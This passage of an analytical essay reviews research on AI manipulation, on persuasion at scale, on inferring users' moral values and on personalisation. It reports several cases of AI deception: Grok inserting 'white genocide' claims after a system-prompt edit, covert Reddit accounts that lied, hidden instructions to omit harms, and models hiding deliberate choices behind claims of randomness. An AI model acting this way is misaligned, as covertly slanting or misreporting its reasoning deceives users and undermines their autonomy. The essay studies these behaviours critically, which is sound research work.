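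Graff argues that autonomy has two conditions. People must be able to act for good reasons, so false news and irrational fears threaten it. Their decisions must also fit their wider commitments, which explains the "own" in his title. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to a concert instead is reasonable, and doing so once does not matter much. But if Sharely repeatedly reaches her when she feels insecure, she may act for good reasons every time and still end up with a life that does not feel like hers.

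The second condition also shows the limits of explanations such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature. A fuller version might help Alice judge whether she has a good reason to go out, but Sharely could still present that reason whenever she is least likely to think of her French.

The philosophers Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen object that people often fall short of autonomy anyway, because of accidents in their surroundings. Graff replies that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that he objects only to risks well above those of everyday life. He thinks social media create such risks because their algorithms can detect individual weaknesses and operate regardless of whether they exploit them.

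This reply depends on evidence. Researchers have established that asbestos causes cancer, whereas Graff has shown how algorithms could undermine autonomy but not how often they do. He presents his examples as illustrations, leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work, and acknowledges that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive.

### Verdicts on the office worker's chatbot

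Three versions of the office worker's case show where the accounts differ. In the first, the employer secretly instructed the chatbot to discourage reports. In the second, the employer gave the same instruction, but a notice disclosed it and the appeal to loyalty to the worker. In the third, nobody wanted to discourage reports, and the slant is a by-product of training the chatbot to encourage return visits. Except in the last row, the table shows whether each version counts as manipulation under each account.

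| Account | Secret instruction | Disclosed instruction | By-product of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes, if it affects the decision | No | No, because nobody intended it |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes, if the employer still does not care whether the worker sees the reasons | Yes for the return visits; doubtful for the silence |
| Noggle | Yes, if it works through a mistake | Yes, if the worker still makes the mistake | Not on the 1996 version, which requires an attempt |
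| Pepp and colleagues | Yes, if it distorts the worker's thinking | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if training kept the slant because of that effect |
| Carroll and colleagues | Probably | Probably not, because it is not covert | Possibly; incentive, intent and harm need testing |
| Graff (is it wrong?) | Yes, if the risk to autonomy is predictable | Less clearly, because the notice may reduce the risk | Yes, if the company should have foreseen the risk |

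The notice matters most to accounts that require covertness. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it would mean the employer had not manipulated the worker, even if the worker read it, was still swayed by loyalty and kept quiet. This seems too lenient, for the same reason that Zaire's knowledge of marketing does not settle her case.

The third version is the hardest to judge. If manipulation requires someone to have intended the silence, this version doesn't qualify, even though the worker receives the same answer as in the first. Pepp and colleagues' condition works better here, but only if the slant was strengthened because of its effect on users' thinking. If users came back simply because the advice was good, the chatbot has not manipulated them.

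## The view that AI's power to manipulate is overstated

Sceptics about AI's power to manipulate doubt that chatbots' skill at arguing has much effect outside experiments. In experiments, the best models now change more minds than professional canvassers do, and sceptics can accept this. Their view also doesn't depend on a particular definition of manipulation. Most of their evidence comes from politics.

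### Received, then accepted

A message changes someone's mind only if they receive it and then accept it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) take this distinction from older research on public opinion, including the political scientist John Zaller's. They use it to explain why experiments may exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion. Researchers usually pay participants to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot, so everyone receives the message, and the result measures only how far they accept it.

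A message's average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which a conversation with a chatbot moved people by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. If 3% of the public had such a conversation, average opinion would move by 0.3 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.6 points, while reaching 10% of the public with the original chatbot would raise it to 1 point.

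Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is only between a quarter and a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

The people most likely to receive a persuasive message can also be the least likely to accept it. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably those most interested in it, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change. People without settled views might be easier to sway, but they seldom raise the subject. This problem predates AI. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland was trying to explain why experiments and surveys gave conflicting results about attitude change.

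### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Much of the available data comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day in November. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses a dataset that Anthropic released earlier in the year. Velez and colleagues also counted topics on the chatbot platform they built for their experiment.

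| Source | Period in 2026 | What the figure covers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* | April–May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
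| Anthropic | Election Day | Politics, broadly | About 10% |
| Anthropic | Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |
| Velez and colleagues | August–September | The midterm elections | 0.7% |

Voting advice accounted for 0.01% of 250,000 conversations, or about 25, which is the sceptics' best evidence. In the spring data, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. People may be even less interested when someone else starts the conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

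However, a topic that makes up a small share of conversations can still involve a large share of users. If every user had 200 conversations in the months before an election and one of them was about how to vote, voting would account for only 0.5% of conversations, even though every user had consulted the chatbot about it. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* makes a related point about Facebook, whose executives used to say that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still thought that 6% could affect elections because the service had billions of users.

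Timing also matters, because the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September, and some of those users were presumably still making up their minds. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, so they may both ask for an answer and accept it. A reader's comment below *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* suggests that information may change preferences more when voters look for it themselves, because they ask about things they are unsure of. If so, experiments in which researchers choose the topic could understate the effect of an answer.

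Election-related use of AI is probably growing. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity rose to just over 1% of total use in the weeks before that year's US vote. That figure also covers other companies' use of Anthropic's models, so it isn't directly comparable with the later figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that the midterms might be the first US elections in which meaningful numbers of voters used AI. Claude's main uses include business and homework, so the figures for it may not reflect how people use other chatbots.

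### Steering that users notice

A company could create more chances to influence users by having its chatbot bring up politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people soon noticed.

Velez and colleagues argue that companies face a dilemma in using chatbots to steer opinion, because subtle steering changes few opinions and more frequent or forceful steering is easier to detect. Users who detect it may leave, and outside auditors can look for it by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. In their eight-week experiment, even the restrained chatbot made users slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it no less.

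This argument applies best to steering that changes the subject, as Grok did. A slant in the answer to a user's own question is harder to notice, and advertising is a more likely motive for it than politics. Tang and Shin (2026) warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that chatbots can work undisclosed, personalised advertisements into their answers. Many of their participants said the AI had affected their decisions. People are unreliable judges of what influenced them, so these reports do not show how large the effect was, but they suggest that users may accept a slanted answer without being put off by it.

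The threat of losing users also deters only those who care more about revenue than about spreading an opinion. A government, or an owner with strong political aims, might accept the loss.

### The missing traces of AI persuasion

If AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, it should have had visible effects by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for such effects and finds almost none. He considers only persuasion through direct argument and information, not what a platform could do by manipulating its recommendations.

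Most of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. He argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

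This evidence is weaker than it looks. It concerns advertisements made with AI, whereas the experiments that worry people mostly involve conversations. In the British experiment, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. The result also doesn't show what would have happened without the advertisements. The advertisements could have gained the Republicans one point while something else cost them five.

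Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant, because some campaigns used chatbots to converse with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. These figures fit the argument about reception well. But a company whose chatbot people already use every day doesn't have to interrupt them to get their attention, as campaigns do.

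Tadepalli also looks at foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report dates from 2024, when models were less capable, and a company can describe only the operations it has caught. Tadepalli also discusses a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. His impression, which he doesn't back with evidence, is that they probably changed no one's mind. Such accounts may also be meant to make an opinion look popular, which they can do without persuading anyone.

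In at least one case, AI was more persuasive in the world than in the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts changed minds about as often as human users at the 98th percentile. In an earlier test at OpenAI, paid raters had placed arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at only about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim, so the lack of the usual ethical limits may explain the better result. However, people come to this forum to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention as a campaign does. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability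 somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's.

A common reply to Tadepalli is that successful covert influence would leave little trace, which is true of small effects. If a slanted chatbot moved 1% of all voters from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race but less than the error in the midterm polls. Velez and colleagues concede that even the small effect they measured could matter in a close election. But if only a quarter of voters used the chatbot and it moved 1% of them, the margin would change by half a point.

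A lack of traces is equally consistent with no influence at all, so this reply gives no reason to believe that hidden influence is common. It also cannot explain the absence of large effects, which would show up in election results even if their source was hidden. Tadepalli's evidence counts against mass conversion by AI, but it has little bearing on shifts of a point or less.

### Reasons that people can inspect

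Simon also questions whether the experiments measure manipulation. He uses "persuasion" to mean rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas he thinks manipulation works by deceiving them. In the British experiment, models were more persuasive when they included more facts in their answers. If those facts are true and relevant, much of the measured effect may come from people learning something, and counting that part as evidence of a power to manipulate would be misleading.

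This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every change of opinion as damage. But Simon's definition of manipulation is narrow. It excludes both the guilt trip by Janice's father and true facts that a system presents only because they work. Klenk would count both as manipulation.

Being able to inspect an AI's reasons may not help people much in practice. The title of Huxiu's commentary means roughly that AI persuades by drowning people, not by understanding them. Someone who receives a dozen statistics in a few minutes can check perhaps one or two, and may be responding to what the facts say or simply to how many there are.

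Honest persuasion could also give the owner of an AI system considerable power. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them true evidence for it. An AI system could be extraordinarily good at finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever deployed the system. Binder compares such a system to a trader who earns a living by enabling exchanges that leave everyone better off.

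Influence that benefits the user may still be unacceptable. Suppose a bank's chatbot advises a customer whose savings earn no interest. Any of three accounts would be better for the customer, but the chatbot mentions only the one that earns the bank the most, and describes its merits truthfully. Even if the customer checks every reason the chatbot gives, they cannot consider the two accounts it left out.

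### Private advice and slow effects

The argument about reception is much weaker outside politics. On Velez and colleagues' platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, more than six times the share for the midterms. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague or change jobs has asked for the advice, and often no rival campaign is arguing the opposite. No polls or election results would reveal an effect either. It may still be hard to change people's minds about their own lives, which they know better than any chatbot. But Tadepalli's evidence and the figures on political conversations have little bearing on this kind of advice.

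Another reply to the sceptics is that small effects may build up over years. This depends on how much of each shift lasts. Suppose that a chatbot moves a user's opinion by 0.1 points every month. If half of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If only 5% fades, the total approaches 2 points and covers most of that distance in about five years. But after two months the totals are 0.15 and 0.195 points, a difference that hardly any experiment could detect. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of growth over eight weeks, which counts against a rapid build-up but not against a slow one.

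## Can a system read a person's moral outlook, and does that make it more persuasive?

The office worker's chatbot inferred that the worker valued loyalty, adapted its answer, and may have been more convincing as a result. But a system may also misjudge someone's values, judge them correctly but fail to adapt its answer, or adapt its answer without becoming more persuasive. Researchers have good evidence that systems can infer some traits, less evidence about how systems use them, and conflicting evidence about whether using them makes systems more persuasive.

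### How software scores text for moral content

Most software that looks for moral values uses moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong mainly by five concerns, which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. People weigh these concerns differently, and in American studies liberals tend to stress care and fairness, whereas conservatives give more equal weight to all five. The list is not settled, as later researchers added liberty and a rival theory divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, including duty to family and respect for property.

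The simplest way to score a text is to count words from a dictionary. *MoVa* (2025) describes two such dictionaries. For the original, experts chose about 32 words per moral concern. For a later one, more than 500 people marked moral content in about 1,000 news articles, which produced 3,270 words, each with a probability of expressing each concern. Counting words takes little computation, but it is crude. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, used a dictionary to score propaganda that they had AI models write. When GPT-4 wrote patriotic "flag waving" texts, 38% of the moral words belonged to care and only 23% to loyalty, although patriotism clearly appeals to loyalty.

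Another method is to train a language model on thousands of texts that people have labelled. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) tested several such models. They measured the chance that a model ranks a text expressing a given concern above one that does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One model scored 0.89 on tweets like those in its training data but only 0.70 on statements of everyday social rules. Fu and Rizoiu's own model scored 0.87 on the tweets and 0.77 on the social rules.

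Researchers can also ask general-purpose language models which moral concerns a text expresses. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models missed much of the moral content that specially trained models caught. But in Fu and Rizoiu's tests, one prompting method did as well as their trained model on debate arguments and better on short descriptions of wrongdoing. Both papers tested models that are well behind today's best.

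All three methods classify texts, which may not reflect their writers' moral outlook. Someone who writes about a betrayal may be quoting a friend or summarising a film. Still, *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* found that Japanese Twitter users' concern for fairness predicted their moral language. A bigger obstacle is that people seldom use moral language. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* found it in only 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts. Most of it concerned fairness or care, so a system looking for language about loyalty would have found very little.

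### Inferring values from other traces

A system can infer a person's moral outlook without any moral language from them if their tastes and habits correlate with their views. In 2013, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict private traits. Their model could distinguish Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. The researchers had to train it on people whose traits they already knew, whereas a large language model has already learned many of these correlations from its training text.

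In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to guess whether people on Debate.org and Reddit were Democrats or Republicans. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and would be about 0.5 for random guesses. Guessing from a user's comments in one non-political Reddit community, GPT-4o scored 0.606, only slightly better than chance. When the researchers combined the guesses about each user and kept only the most confident ones, the score rose to 0.799. Texts about religion, science and health revealed more than texts about sport or fashion, and names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla were useful clues.

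This shows that many weak clues can add up to a fairly reliable estimate, which matters for chatbots that remember months of conversation. But the Reddit users were active partisans whose comments fellow partisans had upvoted, so they were probably easier to classify than people with mixed or mild views. Party allegiance is also a cruder trait than a moral outlook. Inferring that someone votes Republican does not let a system predict whether they would put loyalty to a colleague above honesty to an employer.

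In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried to infer values directly. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day, which was instructed to act as a curious friend but was not instructed to ask about values. A language model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 values. The predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

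Participants mostly agreed that a chart of their conversations represented their values accurately (an average of 3.95 out of 5). They were also worried about companies building such profiles (4.10 out of 5). Their agreement about the chart is weaker evidence of accuracy than the questionnaire, because a fluent explanation can make a doubtful profile seem right. Some noticed that the model had given too much weight to whatever they talked about most, such as work. The office worker's chatbot could have made the same mistake, since two stories about loyalty do not show that the worker values loyalty more than honesty.

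### How an estimate changes the answers

A chatbot can also form an estimate of its user without being told to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates inside an open model from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the user's age, gender, education and social class. The probes were right in at least 94% of cases, but the test conversations were written by AI models playing users of each type. Real people probably give less obvious clues.

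Chen and colleagues then changed the chatbot's estimate of the user to see how its answers would change. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the estimate to low social class, it said there were no direct flights. A user who received the second answer could not have known that someone who sounded richer would have received the first. The experiment shows that such an estimate can change the information a person receives, but not how often this happens when researchers don't alter the estimate.

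A user's political views can similarly change the answers an ordinary product gives. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts opposite opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without mentioning a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The account with Republican opinions received more answers about the economy and local matters, and the one with Democratic opinions received more about democracy and global matters. With so few accounts and questions, some of the difference could be chance. ChatGPT also did not readily save the opinions to its memory, and it saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

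Tailoring like this may be useful, since people with different priorities can reasonably want different advice. It may also mean that people mostly hear what they already believe. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that giving models a profile of the user made them more emotionally in tune with that user, while the effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing.

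### People classified without their knowledge

Companies classified people by their politics and personality before chatbots made it easier. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica. A researcher working with the firm used a Facebook app to collect data from people who took a personality quiz and from their friends, who had not taken it and mostly never knew. Facebook estimated that this might have affected up to 87 million people.

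The Austrian postal service is a clearer case of political classification. From 2017 it used an algorithm to infer Austrians' party sympathies from social and demographic data, and sold the results for targeted advertising, according to a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. One man who had never agreed to this learned that the algorithm had linked him with a particular party. He said this had upset him and made him feel exposed, although the postal service had not passed on his data.

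Facebook kept a list of each user's supposed interests for advertisers. When the Pew Research Center showed American users their lists in a 2019 survey, 74% said they had not known that the lists existed, though they could have found them in their settings. Facebook had assigned a political leaning to 51% of the users.

These cases show that hidden classification happens on a large scale. They concern politics, interests and personality more than moral values, and do not show that the classification changed anyone's mind. Hidden classification can still be objectionable for other reasons, as the Austrian man's reaction suggests.

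### Why people resist moral scoring

*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2023) examines how people feel about AI systems that would openly rate their character or values. Tools already exist that score social media users for sexism or aggression, and Purcell and Bonnefon imagine people one day putting a certified moral score on a CV or dating profile. EU law now bans some forms of social scoring, but not every moral-scoring product.

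They ran four experiments:

- In the first, 446 people in Britain judged whether AI should score various traits. For moral traits, 40% of answers were that it was unacceptable and 26% that it was acceptable. People who expected the scores to be more accurate were more likely to accept them.
- In the second, 495 people answered a questionnaire that placed them in one of 16 moral profiles, according to whether they were above or below the median on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They then guessed how common their profile was. Compared with data from 131,015 earlier respondents, 88% thought their profile was rarer than it really was.
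- The third repeated this with 496 people and paid them for correct guesses. They still underestimated how common their profiles were.
- In the fourth, 506 people mostly expected AI to make more mistakes about unusual profiles. The more they believed this, the worse they expected it to do on their own.

Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people resist moral scoring partly because they overestimate how unusual their morals are. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiments measured each step of the argument separately. They did not change how unusual people thought their morals were to see whether their resistance changed too. They also did not test whether people would object just as much to a human scorer.

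If the explanation is right, people may be badly prepared for hidden classification. Someone who thinks that no machine could work out their values has little reason to suspect that an answer exploits those values. Resistance affects only products that people can refuse. People also have reason to object to an accurate profile, because it is more useful to a manipulator than an inaccurate one.

### When tailoring can work

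Tailoring can help only if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose a campaign has two arguments. Half the public would move by *a* points on hearing the argument that suits them and by *b* points on hearing the other, and the other half would react the opposite way. If everyone hears the same argument, the average shift is (*a* + *b*)/2. If a system picks the right argument for a proportion *p* of people, the gain over using one argument for everyone is:

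(*p* − ½) × (*a* − *b*)

If a matched message shifts people by 10 points and a mismatched one by 8, a system that is right 70% of the time gains only 0.4 points over a generic message. If the shifts were 16 and 2 points, the gain would be 2.8. The gain depends on how well the system reads people and how differently they react to the two messages. If the system is right less than half the time, tailoring makes the message less persuasive than a generic one.

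Moral reframing tailors an argument by presenting it in terms of the listener's values. For example, a campaigner might tell conservatives that pollution defiles the country, rather than that it harms vulnerable people. Kao and colleagues cite research in which reframing made arguments more persuasive, especially when speaker and listener had different values. This research is one of the better reasons to expect that reading someone's moral outlook would help a persuader.

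In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues tested tailoring to personality with Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They targeted users by Likes associated with being extraverted or open to experience. Advertisements that matched the user's inferred personality led to up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Comparing matched with mismatched advertisements overstates the benefit of tailoring. In the example above, the difference between a matched and a mismatched message is *a* − *b*, twice the most that tailoring could gain over a single message.

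Dean Eckles and two colleagues raised a more serious problem in 2018. Facebook shows advertisements to users its algorithm predicts will respond, rather than to users chosen at random. The people who saw the matched versions could therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched versions in ways unrelated to personality, and some of the extra sales may be due to Facebook's selection.

In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people with particular personalities, political ideologies or moral concerns. Participants generally found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones, and in some cases were willing to pay more for a product. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, so the ratings are uncertain evidence of influence.

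*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations instead. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones in both studies, as we would expect from the formula. A persuader therefore has some reason not to tailor appeals unless its profiles are accurate.

### Personalisation against training and facts

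The largest test of AI persuasion is the British research from which the sceptics take several of their figures. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. They tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
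- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with the participants' opinions, demographic details and politics.
- They used the same kinds of data to train a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. The sample was large enough to show that the effect is real, and a persuader with millions of users might still want it. But other changes did much more:

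| Change | Persuasive effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, in open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 8.62 | About 3 |

Facts seem to explain much of the difference. On average, strategies that led models to make one more checkable claim per conversation were 0.30 points more persuasive. Telling a model to use moral reframing made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This counts against the idea that moral appeals are especially persuasive when AI uses them, but not decisively. Hackenburg and colleagues did not give the models scores from a moral questionnaire, so a model had to guess which values to appeal to, and reframing an argument may have left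 less room for facts.

When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured what extra data about the user added to conversations that were already responsive. The conversations averaged seven turns, and even a model without a profile could read the person's objections and answer them. The small effect of personalisation therefore does not show that knowing the user is useless. Answering objections as they come up needs no stored profile, and it may explain some of the advantage of conversations over written messages.

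### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) looked at personal advice instead of politics. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationships with a chatbot. The chatbot received summaries of its earlier conversations with the person in one group, a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and character in another, and no personal information in the third.

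People in the first two groups noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. In all three groups, people felt closer to it as the days went by, and found it more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure, but they had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day. The evidence that personalisation added little to these changes is stronger than the evidence about what caused them.

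After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The memory group's chatbot had instructions on how to personalise but no memories yet, so in that group either the instructions put people off or the difference was chance. In the other personalised groups, people may also have disliked a stranger who seemed to know them. By the fifth day, the gap had narrowed considerably.

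Memory may matter more for what people reveal. The number of personal details people shared rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although people did not report being more open. If this holds up, a chatbot that remembers its users could gradually collect the data for a better profile of them. The trial cannot show whether a better profile would make the chatbot more persuasive, because the chatbots had no instructions to argue for anything.

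### Reading the body during a conversation

A system can also adapt to how someone reacts in the moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people debate a chatbot while wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

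These differences are large for such a small change, but with 24 people, the true effect could be much smaller. The chatbot without measurements also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, so those instructions may account for some of the effect. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could be persuasive in itself. Wei and colleagues did not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

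Participants learned about the sensing halfway through. Its advantage in the ratings then fell from 1.42 to 0.33 points, but there was no clear fall in its effect on opinions. Because the disclosure always came at the same point, tiredness or practice could explain the change in ratings. If the pattern is real, a warning might make people think less of a persuader without reducing its influence on them.

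### Different meanings of "personalised"

Studies disagree partly because they call different things personalisation and compare them with different alternatives. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion from a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. That figure compares GPT-4, given facts about its opponents, with human debaters. It combines the effect of the facts with every other difference between GPT-4 and a person, so it is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' much smaller figure.

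| Study | What the system used | Compared with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic facts and politics | Human debaters | Change of opinion |
| Matz and colleagues, 2024 | Personality, ideology or moral concerns | Untailored messages | Ratings of the message |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, demographic facts and politics | The same models without this data | Change of opinion |
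| Akbulut and colleagues | Earlier conversations or a survey | A chatbot with neither | Closeness, openness and use of advice |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | A chatbot without the signals or related instructions | Ratings and change of opinion |

The amount of data might explain other differences. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that tailoring to characteristics such as religion had stronger effects than tailoring to a previous answer alone. But Hackenburg and colleagues also tried richer data and still gained less than a point, so more data of the usual kind probably isn't enough.

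Researchers also disagree about how much people differ in what persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues' result suggests that they differ little, at least on political issues where most people respond to information. Personal dilemmas could be different, because the answer often depends on which values someone puts first. An appeal to loyalty might sway the office worker but not a colleague. To find out, researchers would have to give a chatbot accurate moral profiles and measure whether it changed people's decisions more than the same chatbot did without them. Matz and colleagues used moral profiles but relied mainly on ratings of short messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion without moral profiles.

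## Can a slanted assistant change opinions without being noticed?

In May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of a player on the Baltimore Orioles. Grok gave them, then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok kept bringing up the subject for a few hours on the social network X, where users can ask it questions publicly.

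When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but xAI gave a similar explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, someone had bypassed the usual review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had explained an incident in February in the same way. The company then published Grok's system prompts.

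Whoever was responsible, the incident shows that a single edit can change within hours what a chatbot tells its users, but it isn't evidence that anyone came to believe the claims. An operator who wanted to avoid notice would slant the answers to users' own questions instead of making the chatbot change the subject.

### How an operator can slant answers

The system prompt is the easiest way to slant an assistant, and it can control several things at once. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a hidden instruction to argue for the benefits of social media for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, word its web searches to find favourable evidence, and cite sources that supported the benefits. A chatbot could do all of this without writing a false sentence.

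Developers can train a model to favour a view by rewarding answers that support it. This takes more work than giving the model an instruction, but it leaves no instruction for anyone to find. A model can also pick up leanings that nobody chose. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own preferences affect which of several options they select. It compares the reasoning a model writes before answering with the reply the user sees. The replies almost never mentioned the influence. In many examples, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would pick an option deliberately, then gave the user the impression that the choice was random.

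People outside the company can influence answers too, by writing web pages for chatbots to find and cite. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, and campaigns have begun to show interest.

Ranking and omission matter most when people ask for help with a choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had chatbots steer shoppers towards sponsored products. They asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Few participants got this right, even when the chatbot argued for the products or a label marked them as sponsored. Most of those who failed had noticed no bias at all, and those who had noticed it were better at naming the products. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, participants detected the bias almost as rarely as when the chatbot did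 not argue for the products at all.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

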